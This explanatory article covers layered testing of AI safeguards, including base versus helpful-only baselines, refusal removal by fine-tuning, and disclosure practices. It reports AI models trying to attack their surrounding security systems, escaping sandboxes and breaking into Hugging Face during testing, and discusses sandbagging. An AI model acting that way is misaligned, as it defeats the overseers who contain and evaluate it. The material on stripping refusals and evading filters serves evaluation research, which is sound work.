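# Testing AI safeguards layer by layer: base models, aligned models, filtered models and production systems

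## The layers of a deployed AI system and the configurations that can be tested

Layered safeguard testing measures an AI system's safety several times, each time with a different set of protections in place. These systems are mostly chatbots and software agents built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies that sell access to these models usually train them to decline harmful requests, give them standing instructions, add filtering programs around them and monitor how customers use them. Testers can send harmful requests to the finished product to measure how often something harmful gets past all of these protections together. They can then repeat the requests with one protection removed, and the difference between the two results shows how much that protection added to the others.

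Some protections are built into the model itself. After initial training, developers train the model further to refuse certain requests, and it keeps this tendency wherever it is deployed. Other protections are separate programs, which *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes as screening, rewriting or routing responses before they reach the user. Much of the difficulty in layered testing arises because a developer can quickly switch off a filter but can't switch off a trained refusal in the same way.

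### One request through the production stack

The production stack is everything that handles a real user's request. Suppose a user uploads a scientific article about a plant toxin and asks a commercial chatbot to summarise how the researchers purified it. A pharmacology student and a poisoner might both ask this in the same words.

The provider's servers first identify the account and check its permissions and history, before they examine the content of the request. They can turn the user away or change how later layers treat the request, so two people can send the same request and get different answers. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on the safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, describes a more cautious setting for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests.

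Next, the company running the product adds the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's words, such as an instruction to keep to medical subjects. The system prompt cannot block anything, and it works only as far as the model follows it. It can change during a conversation. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can add instructions to the system prompt immediately when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories, here permitted and forbidden) detects signs of spam or malware.

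The input filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks the request before the main model sees it. It may check more than what the user typed. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The uploaded article could therefore trigger a block even if the question looks harmless. Because the filter runs before the model answers, it has to judge the toxin question by what the model might write. A designer who wants it to miss very few harmful requests must accept that it will also block some students.

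If the request passes, it reaches the model along with the system prompt, the conversation and the article. The model can answer in full, answer in part (for example, describing the toxin's effects but leaving out the purification steps) or refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines refusal as returning a non-informative response, and notes that it can come from either the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or a separate classifier behind the programming interface (API). A user who reads "I can't help with that" often can't tell which of the two produced it.

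An output filter then checks the model's answer. This requires less inference than input filtering because the filter works from the text the model wrote, but it can block an answer after the user has seen part of it. Many products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a block partway through leaves the opening lines on the screen. Anthropic's billing rules for Fable 5 treat these midstream blocks separately from blocks before any output.

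When a filter flags a request, some products use fallback, which sends the request to another, usually less capable, model. Fable 5 does this for several subjects, including toxicology. Anthropic re-runs the request on Claude Opus 5 and shows a notice that the model has changed, so the student may still get a summary. Opus 5 has its own filters, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that some higher-risk requests fall back again while others are simply blocked. Fallback can mislead testers. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the UK government's AI Security Institute's testing program, explains that when the classifiers of Claude 5 models decline a request, it comes back as a normal response with a stop reason attached, which may not register as an error. When fallback is on, Inspect records which model produced each answer. A test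 script without such a record could attribute a refusal or an answer to Fable 5 when it came from Opus 5.

Monitoring happens mostly after the user has received the answer. By then it cannot withdraw the answer, but it draws on far more information than any filter, since it can compare many conversations and accounts over weeks. Anthropic summarizes single interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in aggregate. Ten individually innocuous questions about solvents, glassware and one plant might form such a pattern. The company can then warn the user or close the account, and it can adjust its filters based on what it finds. When agents carry out long tasks by operating other software, monitoring can also intervene during the work. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions that automatically stop activity they flag as possibly unauthorized.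 In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, whereas over the API the task stops.

Products differ in which of these layers they have and in what order. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses a coarser division into access safeguards (which keep dangerous people out of the system), system safeguards (which keep people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour) and maintenance safeguards (which keep the other two effective over time). *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a taxonomy of safety measures, likewise lists access management and post-deployment monitoring separately from model alignment and content controls. The division matters because a script that sends a thousand prompts to a model from a single approved account tests the system safeguards but barely tests the others.

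### Four configurations and their names

A configuration is one exact combination of model version, safeguards, settings and access level that a tester treats as a unit. Four kinds recur in safeguard testing: base models, aligned models, filtered models and production systems.

- A base model has been through pretraining only. It continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, as if it were filling out an exam paper, and it has had no training in following instructions or in refusing them.
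- An aligned model has had further training to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. No external filter surrounds it.
- A filtered model is an aligned model with an input filter, an output filter or both, but without the account rules and monitoring of a real product.
- The production stack is the whole arrangement that the toxin question passed through above.

Published work uses other names, and their meanings do not match exactly. The *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, distinguishes "bare models" from "AI systems". Its bare models have no external guardrails, but they can be aligned models rather than base models. One example is Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct, which Microsoft trained to follow instructions. Bowen and colleagues use "pre-mitigation model" to mean a model that refuses no requests. Where no such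 version exists, they want the developer to make a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

The definition includes the word "exact" because one model name can cover several configurations. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 switches to an Opus model by default when a filter fires, while API customers must set up the fallback themselves. According to the AI Security Institute, Inspect's fallback option has no effect when the same models run through the cloud services Bedrock, Vertex and Azure. "Fable 5 with its filters on" therefore describes at least two configurations. The date can matter as much as the channel. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A biology result from July therefore no longer describes the product,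 even though the model's name is the same.

### The configuration matrix

The results form a table with configurations as rows, tests as columns and one measurement in each cell. The table below lists the quantity that goes in each cell.

| Configuration | Harmful requests | Deliberate attacks | Legitimate requests | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Share of continuations with harmful content | Little to measure, as there are no trained refusals to defeat | Share of useful answers, often low for want of instruction training | Seldom practicable |
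| Aligned model | Share of requests that get a harmful answer | Share of attacks that defeat the trained refusals | Share that the model refuses | Share of tasks in which the model takes a harmful action |
| Filtered model | Share of requests whose harmful answer also passes the filters | Share of attacks that defeat training and filters together | Share that the model refuses or a filter blocks | Share with a harmful action that no filter stops |
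| Production stack | Share of requests for which harmful content reaches the user | Share of attacks that succeed under the account rules and monitoring in force | Share that any layer refuses, blocks or reroutes | Share with a harmful action that no filter or monitor stops |

The harmful requests in the first column are plainly worded. Deliberate attacks are prompts built to bypass the safeguards. They include jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its refusals, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The agent column needs its own tests because an agent can do damage through its actions and still end with a polite, harmless message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has results of all four types, but its jailbreak tests and main harmful-request tests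 cover the model without the production safeguards.

The table includes legitimate requests to reveal over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking something harmless. A filter that blocked every message would score perfectly on the first two columns. Anthropic deliberately did something close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that refining the filter before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

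"Configuration matrix" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Machine learning researchers usually speak of ablation, which means removing one component while holding the rest fixed to see what changes. Policy writers commonly use the phrase "pre- and post-mitigation evaluation" for comparing a model without safeguards to one that has them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* reports an ablation-type experiment that kept each model fixed and added filters with increasingly large budgets. The rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and every class of filter. Several of the filters were simple, relying on keyword scores or answer length, so the plateau is weak evidence about the trained classifiers in commercial products.

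Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark AILuminate, now mainly of historical interest, published grades for Mistral Large 24.11 and the smaller Ministral 8B in two configurations each. Both models were graded "Fair" when tested through their APIs and "Good" with output moderation added. "Fair" meant more than 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Good" meant between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. Moderation therefore brought both models below the 1.5 threshold, but the grades are too coarse to show by how much. The grades also count only violating responses, so they don't show how moderation affected legitimate ones. MLCommons told readers to "consider the grade for the configuration you employ".

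### Two products with the same score

Two products can have the same overall safety score even though their models and filters perform very differently. In a hypothetical example, products A and B each receive 1,000 harmful requests and each give users 20 harmful answers, a harmful-output rate of 2%. For a model with one output filter, this rate is the share of requests the model complies with multiplied by the share of harmful answers the filter misses. A's model complies with 4% of the requests and its filter catches half of the harmful answers (0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02), while B's model complies with 80% and its filter catches 97.5% (0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02).

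| Harmful answers reaching the user, per 1,000 requests | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| The filter fails | 40 (4%) | 800 (80%) |
| The trained refusals fail, the filter works | 500 (50%) | 25 (2.5%) |

Without the filters, both rates rise from 2%, A's to 4% and B's to 80%. A gap also opens if the filters only weaken. If each filter's catch rate drops by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because attackers have found a phrasing that it misclassifies as harmless, A's rate rises to 2.3% and B's to 8%.

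B is safer than A if a jailbreak makes both models comply with everything, because A's filter misses half of the harmful answers and B's misses very few. The last row of the table assumes that each filter catches the same share of these new harmful answers as it did of the old ones, which a real test would have to check. The score of 2% does not help a buyer choose between the systems. One who expects attacks on the model's training might reasonably prefer B, and one who plans to run the model without the vendor's filter should prefer A.

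### What the model could do, would do and can be made to deliver

A model can also comply with a harmful request without being able to fulfil it competently. B's model agrees to 80% of the harmful requests, but if it knows little chemistry, its instructions for making a poison may be worthless. So three questions need separate answers, which come from different rows of the matrix.

Testers measure a model's capability, or what it could do, using a version that does not refuse, usually a helpful-only one. Bowen and colleagues caution that such a test only approximates the worst case, because testers cannot be sure they have elicited everything the model can do. To measure propensity, or what the model is inclined to do, they test the aligned model with the filters off or only recording. OpenAI built a propensity test from the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark to find out whether a model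 would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The same document gives Astra's success rates at writing software exploits, which are evidence of capability and come from a special access programme for security work. Neither set of figures shows how the system behaves for ordinary customers.

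In a production system, the outcome for a user depends on the account and the channel as well as on the model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar division, asking developers to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools as an example of an affordance. Filters and account rules also affect the outcome. The recitals of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, state that risk assessment should cover the system architecture and the software around the model, because these affect how well the mitigations work. Bowen and colleagues note that even a test of the complete stack gives only a lower bound on the harm a determined user could extract, because the next jailbreak may be one that no tester has tried.

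## The case for testing both the unprotected model and the finished system

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI proposed that companies building the most capable models should test each one both before and after adding safeguards, and report both sets of results. They argued against testing only the finished product, which is what customers use, although doing so could save developers a good deal of work.

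### The argument and its premises

Testers can estimate how much harm people could do with a model if its safeguards failed by testing a version that does not refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak could defeat the safeguards, and so could fine-tuning, in which further training on a small set of examples can undo refusals. Someone could also steal the weights and run the model on private computers, where the developer's filters and account rules would not apply.

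Tests on the protected system estimate the harm people could do through the product. They show whether it refuses dangerous requests and whether it keeps refusing under attack.

The argument also assumes that neither result can be worked out from the other. Suppose that 1% of the dangerous requests sent to a product yield usable help, and that the model agrees equally often to requests it can and can't help with. One model could produce this result by knowing enough to help with half of the requests but agreeing to only 2% of them (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). Another could know enough to help with only 2% but agree to half (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). If a thief removed the refusals, the first model would give usable help with 50% of the requests and the second with 2%. The product's result can't be worked out from the unprotected model's either, because a high score for dangerous knowledge doesn't show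 how often the model would refuse to share it.

These premises support running both kinds of test. The case for publishing both results also assumes that people outside the company need them to make decisions. This step is weaker, because a company could show its results to a regulator in private. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later post on the same argument, asks for fairly little public disclosure. It proposes that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds dangerous-capability thresholds set in advance, and that they consider publishing the raw scores. It also proposes giving government AI security institutes access to the unprotected models themselves.

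"Unprotected" is hard to define, and how far testers should go in removing protections depends on the attacker. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning the model, because anyone who downloads it could do the same.

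### Four combinations of capability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether they are capable of serious harm and whether they comply with harmful requests. The implications of each combination depend on whether users reach the model through the developer's API or the model has open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

| Model | Access through an API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
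| Capable, complies | Unsafe until the developer strengthens the safeguards | Unsafe |
| Capable, refuses | Acceptable while the refusals hold and the weights stay secure | Unsafe, because users can train the refusals away |
| Not capable, complies | Acceptable for now, though the same safeguards would fail on a more capable successor | Acceptable for now |
| Not capable, refuses | Acceptable | Acceptable |

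A company that tests only the product can't tell whether a model that refuses is capable or incapable. Both kinds look safe, but only the incapable one would be safe to release with open weights. Testing only capability doesn't show whether a capable model refuses or complies, which makes a large difference to the risk of offering it over an API.

In the open-weights column, the answer depends only on capability, so a developer planning to release a model's weights learns little from the refusal rate. The case for testing both versions is therefore strongest for models available only through an API.

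### The case study of four 2024 models

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the scheme by applying it to OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developers have long since replaced all four models, so the results are of historical interest.

The researchers had no access to unprotected versions of the models, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of multiple-choice questions about chemistry that is relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They rewrote questions from the set as 39 open-ended requests that a would-be weapon maker might send, and counted how often each model complied. They called a model capable if it answered at least 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and treated compliance above 20% as too high.

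| Model | WMDP-Chem accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests | Class at a 60% capability threshold | Class at an 80% capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Capable, refuses | Not capable, refuses |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Capable, complies | Not capable, complies |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Not capable, refuses | Not capable, refuses |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Not capable, refuses | Not capable, refuses |

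Using the 60% threshold, Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer over an API if OpenAI kept its weights secure, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with broader access, and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same chemistry score, so a test of knowledge alone would not have shown the difference between them.

At a threshold of 80%, no model counts as capable. GPT-4o goes from being a serious concern to a warning about its successors, and releasing o1's weights to the public would look acceptable. The models are the same in both columns. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary and that the exercise is not a formal safety evaluation. A usable threshold would have to be based on evidence about how much a model with a given score helps someone build a weapon, and multiple-choice accuracy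 is a poor guide to that.

The capability scores also come from protected models, although the paper argues that testing protected models can't show what they could do without safeguards. This is partly offset by the mildness of the questions, which give a model little reason to refuse. But safeguards other than refusal training can also lower the scores. OpenAI lists "unlearning", or training a model to lose specific dangerous knowledge, among the safeguards it might use. A model trained this way would do badly on WMDP-Chem, and the test could not show how much of the knowledge an attacker might recover.

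The sample of 39 requests is small. If each request counts once and the requests are independent, GPT-4o's 50% compliance rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 66%, well above the 20% threshold. A rate below 15% means a model complied with at most 5 of the 39 requests. For a model that complied with 5, the interval is about 6% to 27%, so its true rate could be on either side of the threshold. The data are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4o complied too often than that the other three models refused often enough.

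### Four objections

Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection that a developer should need only one safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the developer can show that a model lacks the knowledge to cause serious harm, testing its refusals as well seems redundant. Testing the model's knowledge seems just as redundant if the developer can show that its safeguards hold however capable the model is.

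Bowen and colleagues answer that a model that is safe only because it is incapable gives no evidence about whether its safeguards would protect a stronger successor. OpenAI's record supports this. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. By September 2026 it had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, so the argument from incapability no longer held.

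The alternative, a case that rests wholly on safeguards, requires more confidence than developers yet claim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. While each argument remains uncertain, it is useful to have evidence for both in case one proves wrong. The objection would be stronger for a small model with little dangerous knowledge and no planned successor.

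Another objection is that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI accepts this and says it reassesses its evaluations as prompting methods and supporting software improve. A lower bound is still useful when it is high. If testers get a model to write working exploits for well-defended software, attackers may be able to do at least that much. The limitation matters more when the result is reassuring, so both "not capable" rows in the table of combinations are provisional. If a model later proves more capable than the tests showed, an API provider can add safeguards or withdraw it, but a developer that has released open weights can't recall the copies.

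The third objection is that the scheme addresses misuse but not misalignment, where a model pursues harmful ends that no user asked for. The case study measured how often models complied with dangerous requests. Such a rate would have been little help in predicting the July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, while being tested, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

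Testing both the model and its safeguards can be adapted to misalignment, but the tests have to change. To measure capability, testers ask whether the model could carry out a harmful plan without human direction. They then ask whether it tends to attempt such plans and whether monitoring and restricted permissions would stop it. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against a misaligned model separately from safeguards against malicious users for this reason. A misaligned model might also deliberately perform badly on the capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework suggests finding a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The objection is therefore right about the 2025 study, but it doesn't refute the broader case for testing with and without safeguards.

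The last objection is that someone could steal or misuse an unprotected model once it exists. Some of this risk exists already, because a developer holds weights without refusals from before safety training, and a thief who took the protected weights could remove the refusals. But a ready-to-use helpful-only model still saves the thief some effort and gives a careless or malicious employee something dangerous to work with. Bowen and colleagues therefore want strict security around any access they recommend.

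This objection carries more weight in 2026 than when it was made. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several developers after their models escaped safeguards and sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during testing. A capable model can therefore do damage during a test even if nobody steals it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting its training environment off from the live internet and having its strongest models try to break out. Testing a very capable model without safeguards requires substantial resources for containment as well as for the test itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches, and that security work after the breach seriously delayed research.

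### From a shared scorecard to separate reports

OpenAI had adopted a version of this scheme more than a year before Bowen and colleagues published their argument. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would run the same evaluations on a model before and after mitigations and record both risk levels on a scorecard. It would rate each of four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical. The tests without mitigations would cover base models and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to approximate the worst known case.

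OpenAI used the two ratings for different decisions. It could release a model only if its post-mitigation risk was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or below. A high pre-mitigation rating required tighter security against theft. This follows the logic of the first two premises above, since refusals and filters do nothing to protect a stolen model. In the framework's made-up scorecard, the ratings for persuasion and autonomy both fell from medium to low after mitigations.

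In its system card for o1, OpenAI reported the model's performance on dangerous capabilities, including chemical and biological ones, both before and after mitigation. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues called the card's evaluations the most transparent they had found.

A few weeks after their paper appeared, OpenAI abandoned the method. The change log of the April 2025 framework refers to the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". It does not explain the flaw, but the method has two clear problems. A capability test usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a protected model can score badly because it refuses plainly worded questions, and that is weak evidence that it would resist a jailbreak. And if the questions are mild enough to pass the filters, the score may hardly change even though the safeguards would stop a real attack.

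OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced two separate reports in place of the two ratings. The Capabilities Report, which succeeds the scorecard, assesses whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm might occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. Evidence about safeguards against malicious users might include how much effort a successful attack takes, what share of harmful activity the monitors detect and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak.

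This is better for learning what individual layers do, because the 2023 scorecard treated all mitigations as a single bundle. But it loses the direct comparison that testers get by running the same requests on the model with and without its safeguards and subtracting one result from the other. They can't do this with a capability score and a jailbreak success rate, because the two don't share a scale.

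OpenAI's criticism applies less to Bowen and colleagues than to OpenAI's own earlier framework. Their case study already used separate tests, with multiple-choice questions for capability and open-ended requests for compliance. Testers could still make a fair comparison by sending the same realistic harmful requests and the same attacks to both a helpful-only model and the finished product.

The 2025 framework also left open how effective the safeguards must be. It requires OpenAI to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but gives no general figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the new version clearer about how evaluations and mitigations fit together, but argues that it specifies too little about the required level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

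Astra's Critical rating in September 2026 was still based on the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, although OpenAI had said in August that it would change the framework. Earlier that year, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The planned revision puts more emphasis on the period before release. OpenAI wants it to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, whereas a comparison of the unprotected and finished model mainly covers the moment of launch.

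### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Bowen and colleagues compared public safety reporting for seven models and systems and found that most companies reported one kind of test or neither.

- OpenAI reported both kinds for o1. The researchers faulted it for saying less about o3, the model behind its Deep Research product.
- Anthropic reported capability tests on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not define the term or publish post-mitigation results.
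- Google reported only post-mitigation evaluations for Gemini 1.5, with little detail on method.
- Meta stated that it had found no meaningful uplift (additional help to attackers) from Llama 3.1 in chemical, biological and similar threats, without giving results to support this.
- Alibaba published basic post-mitigation evaluations for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1.

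The criticism of Deep Research was out of date by the time FAR.AI repeated it in July 2025. OpenAI had listed Deep Research in April among the releases for which it had published Preparedness findings.

The 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic cover more configurations. Like the 2025 framework, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* discusses the model's cybersecurity capabilities and its robustness against abuse separately. The GPT-6 Astra system card adds figures on exploit writing and jailbreaks. Anthropic, which had published no post-mitigation evaluations for the Claude models in the survey, now gives some figures on its filters. The fall in Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks shows how many fewer requests the filter diverts, but it does not show how many harmful answers still get through.

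The o1 comparison is still hard to reproduce for Astra because the exploit-writing scores and the jailbreak results come from different tests, and the main jailbreak tests leave out the filters that ordinary customers encounter. OpenAI has disclosed evidence about both dangerous capability and resistance to misuse, as Bowen and colleagues asked, but readers can't tell from the published figures how much of Astra's dangerous capability a determined customer could reach through the product.

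## What counts as the unprotected model

To compare a system with and without its safeguards, testers have to decide which model counts as unprotected. They can choose from four baselines, and the choice changes what the comparison measures.

| Baseline | What the gap between it and the full system measures | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | All training after pretraining, plus every layer around the model | Ability to follow instructions, usable capability, prompt format |
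| Helpful-only model | Refusal training, plus every layer around the model | Often a separate or earlier version, so its skill and accuracy may differ |
| Aligned model with refusal training undone | The same, as far as the extra training removed the refusals | Side effects of the extra training on other skills |
| Aligned model with external filters off | The filters, plus any account rules and monitoring missing from the test | System prompt, tools and fallback, unless testers hold them fixed |

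In a hypothetical example, a finished product gives usable harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests. With the external filters off, the same model gives them to 10%. The base model gives them to 15%, a version whose refusal training testers have undone gives them to 55%, and the helpful-only version gives them to 60%. The developer could truthfully report that its safeguards lower the rate by 9, 14, 54 or 59 percentage points, depending on which version it counts as the unprotected model.

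### Base models

Comparing a base model with its aligned version can understate the effect of safety training, because the training that follows pretraining also teaches the model to follow instructions. In the example, the rate of harmful answers falls only from 15% in the base model to 10% in the aligned model, as if safety training did very little. The rate in the helpful-only version is 60%, so learning to follow instructions raised it by 45 percentage points and learning to refuse then lowered it by 50. If the base model's rate had been only 5%, safety training would have appeared to make the model more dangerous.

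Bowen and colleagues point out, however, that developers may train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case no version has learned only one of them. They also expect a baseline both to lack refusals and to perform about as well as the protected model, or better, on uncontroversial tasks, which a base model often can't do.

A base model can fail at a task even though it has the knowledge for it. Testers can get around this by measuring the probability the model assigns to each possible answer instead of asking it to write one, so the model doesn't need to be able to hold a conversation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used this method on base models. For each biology question, the researchers ran the model once with each of four possible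 answers and calculated the probability of that answer's words, adjusting for length. They counted the question as correct if the right answer had the highest probability.

Base and aligned models also differ in the prompt format they need. Aligned models are trained to respond in a conversation with marked turns, while base models are trained to continue a document. If testers give each model the format that suits it, they change the prompt along with the model. If they use one format for both, they test at least one model in a format it was not trained for.

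Testers also can't assume that a base model never refuses. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) reported that base models declined some harmful requests, though less often than the chat versions of the same models. One plausible reason is that web text now includes many chatbot conversations. Developers may also add similar material on purpose. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no formal instruction training, but about a fifth of the text in their final training stage was instruction-following data. Base and aligned models are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

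### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is usually a better baseline than a base model because it follows instructions, as the aligned model does. Comparing it with the full product measures the combined effect of all the safeguards. Comparing it with the aligned model, with filters off for both, comes close to measuring the effect of refusal training alone.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two releases of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that refusals tended to lower the ordinary model's scores in several tests related to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore took some of the published scores from a helpful-only version.

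That version also came from an earlier point in training than the released model, although Anthropic considers it representative. Experts who used it to plan attacks in a test found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that were guesses. Anthropic saw some of these problems in other versions too, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only one. If so, tests of the helpful-only model may underestimate how much help an attacker would get from the released model after a successful jailbreak.

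It also still refused a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use tasks have both peaceful and harmful applications). Anthropic believes these refusals did not significantly affect its conclusions, but even a few can matter when a score is close to a threshold. On one long virology task the model scored 0.81, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A model capable of 0.81 would score about 0.79 if it refused 2% of the time and each refusal counted as zero. The result mattered little here because Anthropic had already decided to apply the protections meant for models above that level of capability.

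### Models with refusal training undone

When no helpful-only version exists, or outside testers can't access it, testers can fine-tune an open-weight aligned model until it stops refusing.

Bowen and colleagues did this with five of Meta's Llama models, using a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They tested each model before and after on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on the 39 dangerous open-ended requests from their study of commercial models.

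| Model | Chemistry accuracy, before and after | Refusal of dangerous requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22%, 23% | 74%, 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28%, 29% | 84%, 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54%, 52% | 80%, 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64%, 64% | 46%, 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66%, 66% | 64%, 21% |

Accuracy and scores on a test of everyday reasoning barely changed, so the extra training seems to have done little damage to what the models knew. The training removed most of the refusals, but Llama 3.3 70B still refused 8 of the 39 requests. The same model refused only 5% of requests on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, so a tester who used AdvBench alone would have thought the refusals were almost gone.

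Refusals can lower a capability score. A model that could answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, but refused 21% of them, would score about 47% (0.6 × 0.79) if it refused easy and hard questions equally often. Testers can correct for this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

It is less clear whether the retrained Llama models gave better answers to the dangerous requests. According to the automatic grader, accuracy on the open-ended questions rose from 15% to 23% in Llama 3.3 70B, stayed at 15% in Llama 3.1 70B and fell in the three smaller models. Bowen and colleagues don't trust these figures much, because the grader's ratings were sometimes inconsistent. It rated Llama 3.2 3B as refusing 84% of the requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. The experiment is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove and that the knowledge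 measured by multiple-choice questions survives their removal, but it gives little information about how much practical help the retrained models would give.

OpenAI used a more demanding baseline in its 2025 study of gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. To estimate the worst that someone could do with the models after release, the researchers went beyond undoing refusals and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They also let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The resulting model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas.

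Using a specially trained model as the unprotected model works well for deciding whether to release weights, but less well for measuring safeguards. The specially trained model has skills that the original lacked, so the gap between it and the protected model includes those skills as well as the effect of the safeguards.

### Filters off, and the wording of "no safeguards"

The model with its external filters turned off is the cleanest of the four baselines for measuring the filters' effect, because its weights are unchanged. This baseline can't measure the effect of refusal training, which is present whether the filters are on or off.

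Testers still have to report what else they left on, starting with the system prompt. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without its production filters. With no system prompt, the model gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time. With a near-final version of the system prompt from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, the figure was 99.53%, so the share of harmful responses fell from about 5.3% to 0.5% without any filters. Someone who compared the finished app with the bare model would wrongly credit the filters with that improvement.

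On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when Anthropic's filters flag a cybersecurity request. The filters fired consistently across all the company's tests of hacking skill, so comparing results with and without them would mostly measure the difference in skill between the two models.

Many developers describe a baseline with a phrase, such as "without guardrails", that could refer to more than one of these configurations. Meta used that phrase in CyberSecEval 3, a 2024 report on the cybersecurity risks of its Llama models. Bowen and colleagues noticed that the models still refused requests, and inferred that some safety measures remained in place. Meta may have meant only that it had removed the external filters. MLCommons uses "guardrails" to mean such filters when it describes its bare models. A reader who assumed that Meta had tested a helpful-only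 model would mistake some refusals for a lack of hacking skill and underestimate what the model could do for someone who got past them.

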